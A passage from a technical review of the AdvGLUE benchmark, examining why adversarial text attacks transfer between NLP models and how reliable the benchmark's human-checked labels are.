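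Attacks transfer easily between networks that differ only in their random start, but can transfer much less well between different architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images to fool one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on others built for the same task. A basic iterative attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16, which is another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a transformer. Learning the same task therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. A more elaborate attack called GRA, also made on ResNet-50, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT, which shows that the networks shared many weaknesses the basic attack had missed.

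### What this implies for words and typos

A word substitution changes the input text, so it can transfer between models. Every model given "Bybble" receives the same six letters. Even CompAttack's changes can transfer, because it searches among a model's internal vectors but outputs ordinary text.

However, models start to process the text differently at the first step. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and different models have different vocabularies. One might cut "bybble" into "by" and "bble", and another into "b", "yb" and "ble". Each model then looks up its own vectors for the pieces. Training has taught both models roughly the same meaning for a common word, however it is split. But it has not made their responses similar for a misspelling that was in neither model's training data. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that mismatched tokenization reduces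 transfer more than any other factor they tested.

In their data, examples made against word-based models fooled character-based models about 22% of the time, while examples made against the BERT family, which reads sub-words, fooled them 32.8% of the time. This is another hint in favor of the tokenizer account, which predicts this order because sub-words lie between words and characters. However, the BERT family also differs from the other models in many other ways.

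Even random typos affect models unevenly. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) misspelt one word in each MNLI hypothesis. One model that relied on whole-word vectors fell from 74.2% accuracy to 51.1%, while another that also read characters fell only from 73.7% to 68.3%. But a simpler whole-word model also lost just five points. Naik and colleagues suggest that the way a model combines words matters too, since this one averages over all positions in the sentence, which dilutes the effect of one misspelt word.

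If differences between tokenizers limit the failures that models share, models should do better on AdvGLUE's typos than on its synonym swaps. The scores that Wang and colleagues report only partly support this. DeBERTa scores 74.9 on typos and 65.1 on the synonyms chosen by TextFooler, but ELECTRA's scores are nearly equal, at 45.1 and 43.1, and BERT does worse on typos, with 32.0 against 42.0. The comparison is also a weak test, because BERT and RoBERTa split words differently and AdvGLUE's transfer filter had already removed typos that worked with only one of their tokenizers.

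### How closely do two models have to agree?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put a number on the similarity that transfer needs. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss, a measure of how wrong it is on an input, and let $\hat{\ell}$ be the surrogate's. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by roughly $\delta\cdot\nabla\ell$, where $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient. The attacker can't see that gradient, so the best available move is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by

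$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would achieve $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct damage that transfers: all of it at 0°, half at 60° and none at 90°.

The formula separates two factors that raw transfer rates combine. The length $\|\nabla\ell\|$ depends only on the target and describes how fragile it is under any attack, while the cosine depends on both the surrogate and the target. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. If a surrogate's loss changes a lot when its training data are resampled, an attack is likely to find a quirk of that one training run.

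The tests used images of the digits 8 and 9 and Android apps, with several kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Attacks tended to transfer better when the gradients of the surrogate and the target were more closely aligned. The simpler versions made better surrogates and were harder to fool as targets. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did almost as well as those trained on all of it, even though they shared no training images with the target.

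The Android experiment is closer to text than the digit experiment. Each app is represented by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them but remove none. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted this attack much better than the one on digits. The digit attack shifted almost every pixel slightly, so it affected every tree, while the app attack changed only a few features and left many trees unaffected. Word substitutions also change only a small part of the input, which may partly explain why LSTM examples transfer poorly to the BERT family, which seems to draw on more of the words in a sentence.

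The formula doesn't apply directly to language models, for two reasons. First, it assumes a small change, but replacing a word is a jump from one vector to another. Second, a text model's gradient is usually taken with respect to its own word vectors, which are internal numbers of the kind Gupta and colleagues describe. Two models can respond identically to every word and still have word vectors that point in unrelated directions, so the angle between their gradients would be meaningless. It would be fairer to test both models on the same list of word swaps, record how much each swap raises each model's loss, and correlate the results.

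Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, and they vary it mainly through regularisation, which penalises overly intricate fits. Complexity in this sense is different from the number of layers, which had little effect on transfer in text. Their findings therefore don't establish whether BERT should be a better surrogate than an LSTM.

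### Features that predict well and break easily

Alignment describes how two models are alike without explaining how they came to be so. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

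$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0.$$

Many features help a classifier predict the right label but become misleading when an attacker makes a small change to the input. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a classifier learns these fragile features along with the robust ones. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts "cat", a network will use it alongside ears and whiskers. Another network trained on similar images will probably learn the same pattern, and an attack that flips the pattern will fool both.

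To show that such patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly until a standard network classified it as another class, then gave it that class as its label. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, they assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, and the network still classified 43.7% correctly.

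The researchers then tested transfer by training five architectures on a set of the harder kind, made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that does well after this training must be good at learning the fragile features that the ResNet-50 uses, so examples made against the ResNet-50 should transfer to it more often. As expected, accuracy after this training predicted how often those examples fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture.

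That confirmation rests on only five architectures and one source network, and all of it concerns images. Ilyas and colleagues also note that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not use such features, do not transfer and are useless for training a new network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), also on images, argues that fragile features are related to robust ones, so the division between the two kinds is less sharp than it looks.

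The definitions carry over to text if $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted word changes. "Contains the word 'routine'" is a useful feature for spotting negative film reviews, but it fails when an attacker is allowed to replace "routine" with "everyday". Such features are easier to identify in text, where anyone can count words, than in images, where nobody can name the pixel pattern that the networks used.

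### Shortcuts that come from counting words

Yuan and colleagues did count them. Their best word-replacement rules came from an ensemble of models, but they also made a second set from the training data alone. For a word $w$ and a label $z$, they computed how much more often the two occur together than chance would give:

$$\text{PMI}(w,z) = \frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)}.$$

A swap from $w$ to $\hat{w}$ in a text with label $z$ then gets the strength

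$$[\text{PMI}(w,z)-\text{PMI}(\hat{w},z)] + \sum_{z'\neq z}[\text{PMI}(\hat{w},z')-\text{PMI}(w,z')].$$

The strongest swaps replace a word typical of the right label with a synonym typical of another. In positive reviews, for example, "brilliant" becomes "brainy", which has a score of zero with the positive label because no positive review in the training data contains it. "Brainy" isn't a negative word. It is probably just rare and happened to appear only in negative reviews, but every model trained on these reviews learns from the same chance imbalance.

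The table gives the share of texts on which each set of rules fooled a model, averaged over the models in each row.

| Models | Dataset | Rules from word counts | Rules from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | AG News | 39.6% | 69.0% |
| All 63 | Film reviews | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| BERT family | AG News | 19.7% | 33.0% |
| BERT family | Film reviews | 45.1% | 58.3% |

The attacker used no surrogate for the rules in the third column, so the attack could not rely on aligned gradients or on another network's quirks. The success of these rules is the best evidence in text that weaknesses can come from the dataset. But the columns differ, so there may also be other causes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to context and to characteristics of the networks, which word counts cannot capture.

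Any word swap would have produced some of this success. When Jin and colleagues replaced about one word in six at random, BERT misclassified roughly a fifth of the film reviews it had previously classified correctly. The counting rules had a higher success rate, 45.1% for the BERT family, but they could change up to 30% of the words. A fair control would replace the same number of words in the same reviews with random synonyms.

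### Negation, word overlap and "and true is true"

Inference datasets have well-documented shortcuts because of how people wrote them. For SNLI and MNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not". *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes the resulting link between cue and label as one that holds in the training data and may not hold elsewhere. If $b(x)$ is a superficial cue such as the presence of "not", then the label distribution $p(y\mid b(x))$ in training differs from $q(y\mid b(x))$ in the test data, even if the cue is equally common in both.

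On MNLI, such cues alone give accuracy well above the 35.4% scored by always choosing the most common label. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not judge whether it followed from the premise, got 52.5%. A small classifier that used the shared and unshared words, the presence of negation and the difference in length got 65.4%. In another experiment, an artificial cue added to SNLI gave away the label during training but not in the test. When most of the training examples contained the cue, normally trained models learned to rely on it and became much less accurate on the test.

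One of AdvGLUE's distraction items has the premise "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn." and the hypothesis "Severn said the people were not welcome there". The attack adds "and true is true". This does not change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, but BERT, RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble all switched their predictions from entailment to contradiction.

Negation can't explain why the models failed, since the added words contain none and the "not" was there before. Word overlap is a better candidate, but it should have led the models to answer "neutral" rather than "contradiction". The addition lowers the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise from four of eight (50%) to five of twelve (42%), and models that rely on overlap should treat a fall as a sign that the two sentences are unrelated.

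The phrase comes from Naik and colleagues, who added it to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set and tested six models that predate BERT. They called this the word-overlap test, although it reduces overlap. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), which applies the test to later models, also describes it as reducing overlap. The six earlier models' average accuracy fell from about 71% to 53%. This time the errors did fit the overlap account. Wrong answers of "neutral" made up 33% to 39% of each model's errors on ordinary data, and 43% to 86% after the phrase was added.

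A second version added "and false is not true", and average accuracy fell further, to 47%. If "not" had triggered the negation shortcut, the models should have labelled more pairs as contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. They concluded that the loss of word overlap mattered more than the negation, because the extra errors were again mostly "neutral" labels.

Other results also count against the overlap account. In a third version, the researchers added "and true is true" five times to the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. This removed none of the words the two shared, yet accuracy fell to 53%. He et al. found that their classifier built on overlap and negation lost little accuracy on these tests. If the added phrases worked mainly by triggering those two shortcuts, that classifier should have lost the most accuracy.

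A simpler possibility is that the models never learned to ignore irrelevant text because their training data contained so little of it. Naik and colleagues retrained a bidirectional LSTM with "and false is not true" added to a copy of every training example. Its accuracy on examples with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary data. But its accuracy with "green is not red" was only 49.0%, so it had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant text in general.

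The shortcut explanation accounts well for word swaps in reviews but only partly for the distraction items, and it predicts the wrong error for the Severn example.

### A shared weakness or a hard input?

Wang and colleagues say that AdvGLUE's transfer filter selects examples that exploit "biases shared across different models". Critics of this kind of filtering had objected that a model could top the leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scores even lower than RoBERTa, so many models must share the vulnerabilities.

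That reply merges two claims. One is that models share a weakness, so the same edit misleads them all. The other is that some inputs are hard for any model, so almost any edit is enough to cause an error. Let $m_g(x)$ be the margin by which model $g$ prefers the right label before the edit, and let $d_g(x,a)$ be how much of that margin edit $a$ takes away. The model fails when

$$d_g(x,a) > m_g(x).$$

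Two models can fail on the same altered text because they share a weakness, so the edit greatly reduces both models' margins for the correct label. They can also fail because both margins were tiny before the edit. Many edits would cause errors on a lukewarm film review that every model only narrowly classifies as positive, and keeping only items that three surrogate models misclassified also favours such reviews. ELECTRA's low score is consistent with either explanation.

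Some results suggest that models share weaknesses. Adversarial examples made within the BERT family fool its members more than twice as often as examples made against other architectures. The source of the edits would not matter so much if the errors came only from difficult inputs or a fragile target model. The word-replacement rules also suggest shared weaknesses, since one swap can cause errors across many texts. However, random replacements also cause a fair number of errors, which can be explained without a shared weakness.

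Researchers could separate the two with an experiment. They would start with texts that every model classifies correctly and group them by the size of the models' margins. They would then make two altered versions of each text, one by attacking a surrogate and one by random substitutions that match the attack's changes in number of words, position and closeness in meaning. People would label both versions, and the researchers would discard any text whose correct label had changed or become doubtful. They would then test the remaining texts on models that played no part in the attack.

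Suppose the attacked versions fool a new model 35% of the time. If matched random versions fool it 33% of the time, the surrogate contributed almost nothing, and the texts were ones where many edits would change the prediction. If the random versions fool it 10% of the time, most of the damage comes from a weakness that the surrogate and the new model share. The gap should also hold among texts with large margins, where most edits would not change the prediction. AdvGLUE has no matched random versions, so its scores can't provide this comparison.

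A further step would test where the shared weakness comes from. He and colleagues train a model to avoid known shortcuts by first fitting a deliberately limited classifier $p_s$, which sees only the superficial cues $I(x)$. They then train the main model $p_d$ so that the two together predict the label:

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p_s(y\mid I(x))\; p_d(y\mid x).$$

The main model learns mostly from examples where the cues give the wrong answer, because it has little left to learn from the others. At test time, the researchers use only the main model. They could test an ordinary model and one trained this way on the same attacked and random versions of texts. If the gap in results between the two versions is smaller for the second model, the shortcuts were helping the attack to transfer. If the gap stays the same, the models have something else in common.

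## How was AdvGLUE built, and are its labels right?

AdvGLUE's test set has 4,978 items. Nearly two thirds are GLUE texts that were altered by automatic attacks, fooled three models, and were then checked by human annotators. The rest did not go through those checks. Most of the checked labels are probably right, but the published agreement figures make them look more reliable than they are.

### Fourteen sources of hard text

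Wang and colleagues started with GLUE's development sets, using all 872 sentences for SST-2, all 277 pairs for RTE and samples of 1,000 items from the larger tasks. They altered these texts with eight automatic attacks and took distracting additions and human-written items from six other sources.

| Source | What it does | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspells important words by adding a space, dropping or swapping letters, hitting a neighbouring key, or using a lookalike such as 0 for o | 933 |
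| TextFooler | Swaps important words for near neighbours in a collection of word vectors | 431 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Swaps in words that BERT predicts from the context | 324 |
| SememePSO | Takes substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and searches for the most damaging combination | 496 |
| CompAttack | Mixes typos, synonyms and words that fit the context | 362 |
| SCPN, T3 and AdvFever | SCPN paraphrases a sentence into a chosen grammatical structure. T3 alters the vector at the root of the sentence's syntax tree and generates new text from it. AdvFever rewrites sentences that fit one of 23 templates. | 672 |
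| StressTest and CheckList distractions | Add phrases such as "and true is true", web addresses or user handles | 1,013 |
| CheckList templates | Test whether a model follows negation and the order of events | 303 |
| StressTest number problems | Test inference about quantities | 194 |
| ANLI | Inference pairs that people wrote in order to fool a model | 193 |
| AdvSQuAD | Pairs a question with a sentence that only looks like its answer | 57 |

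Each automatic attack ran against three surrogate models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Two of the three use RoBERTa, so text that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other.

### What each filter removed

The transfer filter came first. It kept a text made against BERT, RoBERTa or the ensemble only if the text also fooled the other two.

Wang and colleagues then checked how much each text differed from the original. For word-level attacks, they dropped any text with more than 15% of its words changed. This limit allows three changes in a 20-word review but none in a six-word review, where one change is 17% of the words. For attacks on sentence structure, they kept the versions with the highest BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares BERT's vectors for the words in two texts.

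The surviving texts went to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A hundred workers tried out for each task, and those who got at least 17 of 20 ordinary GLUE items right qualified. Their number ranged from 33 for MNLI to 70 for SST-2. Five qualified workers labelled each altered text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed on a label and it matched the original label.

On SST-2, the average attack success rate was 63.5% before filtering. After filtering, the attacks had produced a usable text for only 6.5% of the items that the surrogates originally classified correctly. On MNLI, the rate fell from 65.5% to 3.8%. AdvFever lowers these averages because few sentences fit its templates, and it succeeded on only 0.6% of SST-2 items. Without AdvFever, the SST-2 averages would be 72.5% and 7.4%.

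For the five word-level attacks, Wang and colleagues also report where the losses occurred. Out of every 100 texts that fooled the surrogate they were made against:

| What happened to the text | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool both other surrogates | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| Had more than 15% of its words changed | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed on a label | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.0 |
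| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 |

The first row also measures transfer. About 38% of successful word-level attacks on SST-2, and about 59% on MNLI, also fooled the other two surrogate models. Nobody had checked the labels at that stage, so both figures include texts whose correct answer had changed.

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the attacks' output either changes the meaning or misleads human annotators. Their counts don't support this. On SST-2, automatic filters removed 78 of every 100 texts before any annotator saw them, and the annotators rejected 12 more. But a text the filters removed may still be valid, for example if it fooled BERT but not RoBERTa.

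The rejection rate among texts that reached the annotators is more informative, and it is still high, at 53% on SST-2 and 71% on MNLI. Some of those rejections were not caused by the attacks. When Wang and colleagues gave the qualified workers 100 unaltered examples per task, the majority vote disagreed with GLUE's own label on 5% of SST-2 items and 15% of MNLI items.

The kind of attack makes a large difference. This table gives the share of texts that passed among those the annotators saw, calculated from the same counts:

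| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 78% | 65% |
| CompAttack (mixed) | 50% | 17% |
| BERT-ATTACK (contextual words) | 48% | 20% |
| TextFooler (nearby word vectors) | 37% | 22% |
| SememePSO (HowNet substitutes) | 35% | 23% |

Typos preserve the original label most reliably because readers still understand "mathcing programs" as "matching programs", while a substitute word can change the meaning. This is also why TextBugger, a typo-based attack, contributed more items to the test set than any other automatic attack.

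### The third that skipped curation

Wang and colleagues exempted 1,760 items from curation: 1,013 with distracting additions and 747 that people wrote or built from templates. They reasoned that these items were valid by definition or that other annotators had already checked them. They don't say whether the items had to fool the surrogates, although all the ones they print do. On the AdvGLUE website, the developers describe each example as "highly agreed among human annotators", but AdvGLUE's own annotators never voted on these 1,760 items.

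The argument from definition is sound for the distracting additions, because neither "and true is true" nor a web address changes the right answer. But these items keep any label errors already in GLUE. If the 15% disagreement on ordinary MNLI items is typical, most annotators would reject the label on roughly 58 of MNLI's 386 distraction items.

The human-written items raise a different problem because they aren't altered GLUE sentences. One ANLI premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The right answer is "neutral", but all three surrogates answered "contradiction". This pair has no earlier version that the models got right, so their errors reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the effect of a perturbation. ANLI's writers worked in rounds to make the items hard for models. They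 wrote items to fool a model, its developers trained it further, and the writers tried again.

Human-written items make up 21% of AdvGLUE's MNLI test set, 15% of QQP, 14% of QNLI, 11% of SST-2 and none of RTE. A fall in score from GLUE to AdvGLUE therefore combines two comparisons, GLUE against human-written items and GLUE against the rest, in proportions that differ by task.

Some source sentences also count more than once. Wang and colleagues set aside 90% of the original texts for the test set, which for SST-2 is about 785 sentences, but their breakdown lists 942 curated SST-2 items, so several must be different alterations of the same sentence. The printed QNLI examples include the same question about the population of the Dutch Republic twice, once with a web address added after it and once paired with a sentence in which "huge" has become "hu ge". Sentences that are easy to attack can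 therefore enter the test set several times, and those on which every attack fails are left out.

### How much the agreement figures prove

Wang and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the curated labels are reliable. One is Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over items, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. They describe values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. The other is "human accuracy", for which they picked one of an item's five annotators at random and checked that person's answer against the majority's.

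| Task | Kappa before curation | Kappa after | Kappa on ordinary GLUE | Human accuracy, AdvGLUE | Human accuracy, ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 87% | 89% |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 89% | 80% |
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 92% | 86% |
| QNLI | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 85% | 86% |
| QQP | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 89% | 86% |

The low agreement among annotators before curation is good evidence that the attacks produce a lot of unclear text. On QNLI, the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

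The rise in kappa after filtering is weaker evidence, because the selection rule guarantees much of it. Five annotators form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six agree when it splits 4–1, and four agree when it splits 3–2. The rule deletes every 3–2 split, so kappa was bound to rise.

Human accuracy has an even firmer floor. Every curated item has at least four annotators on the majority side, so a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority at least 80% of the time, apart from luck in the draw. If $s$ is the share of items with one dissenter, the expected accuracy is

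$$0.8s + 1.0(1-s) = 1 - 0.2s.$$

The 87% on SST-2 therefore means that at least one annotator dissented on about 65% of the curated reviews. The kappa of 0.52 implies a similar share, about 58%. Both shares are high for a task as simple as telling praise from criticism.

The effect is clearest in the MNLI row, where people appear to do better on attacked inference items (89%) than on ordinary ones (80%). The attacks can't have caused this difference. The 80% compares annotators with GLUE's labels on a random sample, while the 89% compares them with one another on items chosen because they agreed. It would therefore be a mistake to use 89% as the human score that a model ought to reach.

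Some unclear items will also have passed by luck. Suppose a review is so garbled that each annotator is equally likely to call it positive or negative. The chance that at least four of the five pick the original label is 6 in 32, or 19%. If half of the SST-2 texts that reached the annotators were like this, they would make up about a fifth of those that passed. Half is a guess, but a plausible one, since the annotators rejected more than half of the texts they saw. Five annotators who had no part in choosing the items could settle this by relabelling them.

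### Some items in print

The examples that Wang and colleagues print give a feel for what passed.

| Task and attack | Change | Label | Does the label still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-ATTACK | A clever idea is "far less funny than the original" → "far smaller funny than the original" | Negative | Probably, if the reader takes "smaller" to mean "less" |
| SST-2, AdvFever | "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" → "There exists a lot more fun than the film", followed by a garbled clause about the game's name | Negative | Hard to say |
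| QQP, SememePSO | People who have "influenced your life" → "infected your life", paired with a question about people who influenced you | Duplicates | Doubtful |
| QQP, SCPN | A question about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 → "You can learn MMA at 24?", paired with another about learning it at 24 | Not duplicates | No |
| RTE, SememePSO | 2.7 million people "are infected with HIV" → "exist infected with HIV" | Does not follow | Yes |

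The martial-arts question pair has the clearest label error. The original questions were about two different ages. SCPN's paraphrase changed 26 to 24, which made the questions duplicates. All three surrogate models correctly answered "duplicates", but AdvGLUE counts their answers as failures. Edits like this tend to pass the transfer filter, so only the annotators can catch them.

"Far smaller funny" is a milder case. The phrase is no longer English, but hardly anyone would read it as praise, so a model that switches to "positive" has made a mistake. The first SST-2 item in Hugging Face's copy of the development set is similar. It describes "an uneven treat that bores fun at the democratic exercise", where the reviewer almost certainly wrote "pokes fun". The rest of the sentence supports its positive label, although a careful reader could fairly count "bores" against the film.

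Among about 20 printed examples, one label is plainly wrong and a few are doubtful. This suggests that requiring four votes out of five did not remove every bad label, but examples picked for a paper can't give an error rate.

### What other studies found when they asked people

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and how people classify a text. Later researchers tested this claim and reached very different conclusions, mainly because they asked people different questions.

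Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether changes to a review preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". One text changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in half of the altered texts than in their originals.

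They then tightened the attack until people did agree that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the threshold for whole sentences to 0.98, and rejected new grammatical errors. Against BERT, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI, although nobody rated the MNLI texts. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop on the film reviews, where the success rate was 52.9% without it. AdvGLUE's version of TextFooler set this threshold at 0.8 for sentiment and 0.7 for the other tasks, so it let through many substitutes that the stricter version would have blocked.

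The harshest estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*. They ran four attacks against BERT on news items and Yelp reviews, then showed crowd workers individual word swaps inside a short stretch of the surrounding text. The workers rated on a seven-point scale whether each swap preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above 5, the point for "somewhat agree". For BERT-ATTACK it was 7%. If $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the share of attacks with only acceptable swaps is about

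$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1% if it changes three. Averaging these chances over each method's attacks gave about 4% valid texts for TextFooler and a lower share for the other methods.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. If acceptable swaps tend to occur together, because some texts have many words with real synonyms, the true share is higher, perhaps much higher. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too high, because readers may object to several swaps together even if they would accept each one alone. Their standard is also stricter than AdvGLUE's, since a swap can alter the meaning of a review without changing it from positive to negative.

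In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked people which label they would give a text, which is the question that matters for AdvGLUE. The 378 participants judged over 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered with nine word-level attacks. They gave the right label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, which is not statistically different from the originals. It was 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK and 63.5% for PSO, which AdvGLUE calls SememePSO.

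About 4% of TextFooler's texts are valid if every swap has to preserve the meaning, while about 86% of judgements are right if only the label has to stay the same. The second standard is the relevant one for a classification benchmark.

That makes AdvGLUE's rejection rate puzzling. If each annotator gave TextFooler's texts their original label 85.9% of the time, the average text would get 0.7 dissenting votes out of five. A text needs at least two dissenting votes to fail AdvGLUE's rule, so at most 35% of texts could fail, however those votes were distributed. On SST-2, 63% of the TextFooler texts that reached the annotators failed.

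The reviews and the annotators differed, which may explain some of this. But the transfer filter probably explains a good part of it, because it had already discarded most of the texts that fooled only one or two surrogates and kept those whose right answer had become doubtful for everyone. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a similar result. After a synonym swap, people kept the same verdict on 85% of ordinary texts but only 71% of texts constructed so that the swap would change a model's answer.

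Newer studies mostly agree that a large share of altered text is invalid, with rates that vary by attack:

- *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human check on financial news. The original label survived in 59% of the new attack's texts and 50% of those from the strongest rival. An ordinary paraphrasing model kept the label every time, but fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often as the new attack.
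- Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe a competition to fool misinformation detectors. Three annotators judged 680 of the entries, and the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* records that 47% kept their meaning, 36% changed it and 17% made no sense.
- One team in that competition did far worse. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), its members report that only 7% of their judged samples kept the original meaning. They blame a language model that proposed words to fit the context, sometimes antonyms, which is also how BERT-ATTACK finds its substitutes.
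- *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge. It labelled 91.5% of original film reviews correctly, but gave the original label to only 61% to 66% of the versions that five attacks had altered. GPT-4o is itself a language model, so some of its errors may be transfer rather than changed meaning.

*PromptRobust* (2023) is the main exception. Five volunteers accepted at least 85% of a sample of altered prompts as equivalent to the originals. However, the researchers had already tuned each attack to preserve meaning, and the attacks altered the instructions given to a model, not the reviews or sentence pairs it had to classify.

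### Why a similarity score is no substitute for a reader

Most attacks rely on an automatic measure to preserve meaning, and several studies explain why this works badly. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attribute the problem to how the measures are trained. A network trained to predict words from their context represents "good" and "bad" similarly, because both fit into "This movie is so ...". Two reviews with opposite verdicts can therefore get a high similarity score. The researchers had five annotators rate pairs of texts and concluded that up to 70% of the examples from some attacks should be discarded.

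The lists of substitutes have a similar weakness. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that lists drawn from word vectors or from BERT contain very few real synonyms, and that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence needs. Hauser and colleagues found that, of the four attacks they tested, BAE produced the worst swaps despite its very strict threshold for sentence similarity. When they required substitutes to be at least moderately similar to the original word, BERT-ATTACK's success rate on news items dropped from 79% to 21%. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that automatic measures also matched the judges' verdicts poorly in the CLEF competition.

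AdvGLUE uses BERTScore to choose among the paraphrases from SCPN and T3, so it is exposed to the same weakness there. But people also read the results, which is the main reason to trust AdvGLUE's labels more than the raw output of any of its attacks. This review addresses the most serious criticism in these studies, that many "successful" attacks change the right answer, but only for the 3,218 curated items. Even among those, it can miss errors, as the martial-arts question shows.

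The 15% limit may do little to make the labels more accurate. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of altered words and whether people gave the right label, though people found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious. They tested only reviews of up to 50 words, so the result may not apply to inference tasks like MNLI. If it does, the limit removed 39% of MNLI's successful word-level attacks without making the remaining labels more accurate.

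Curation also does not resolve complaints that the text is unnatural. People in the same study suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of altered reviews, against 21% of originals, and Wang and colleagues deliberately kept typos and broken grammar wherever annotators agreed on the label. Unnatural text is a problem for someone trying to get spam past both a filter and a reader, but it is acceptable in a test of whether models can read damaged text, as long as each example has a clear right answer.

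Wrong labels could account for only a modest part of AdvGLUE's low scores. If a fifth of the curated labels were wrong, a model that read every item correctly would still average in the mid-80s, about twice ELECTRA-Large's 41.69.

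## Where does ELECTRA-Large's fall from 93.16 to 41.69 come from?

More than half of the fall comes from two of the five tasks, MNLI and RTE, where ELECTRA-Large does far worse than random guessing. On the other three tasks it does about as well as DeBERTa, the model with the highest AdvGLUE average in the original study. The two low scores are strange enough that an evaluation mistake could have produced them, though there is no direct evidence of one.

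### The ten models

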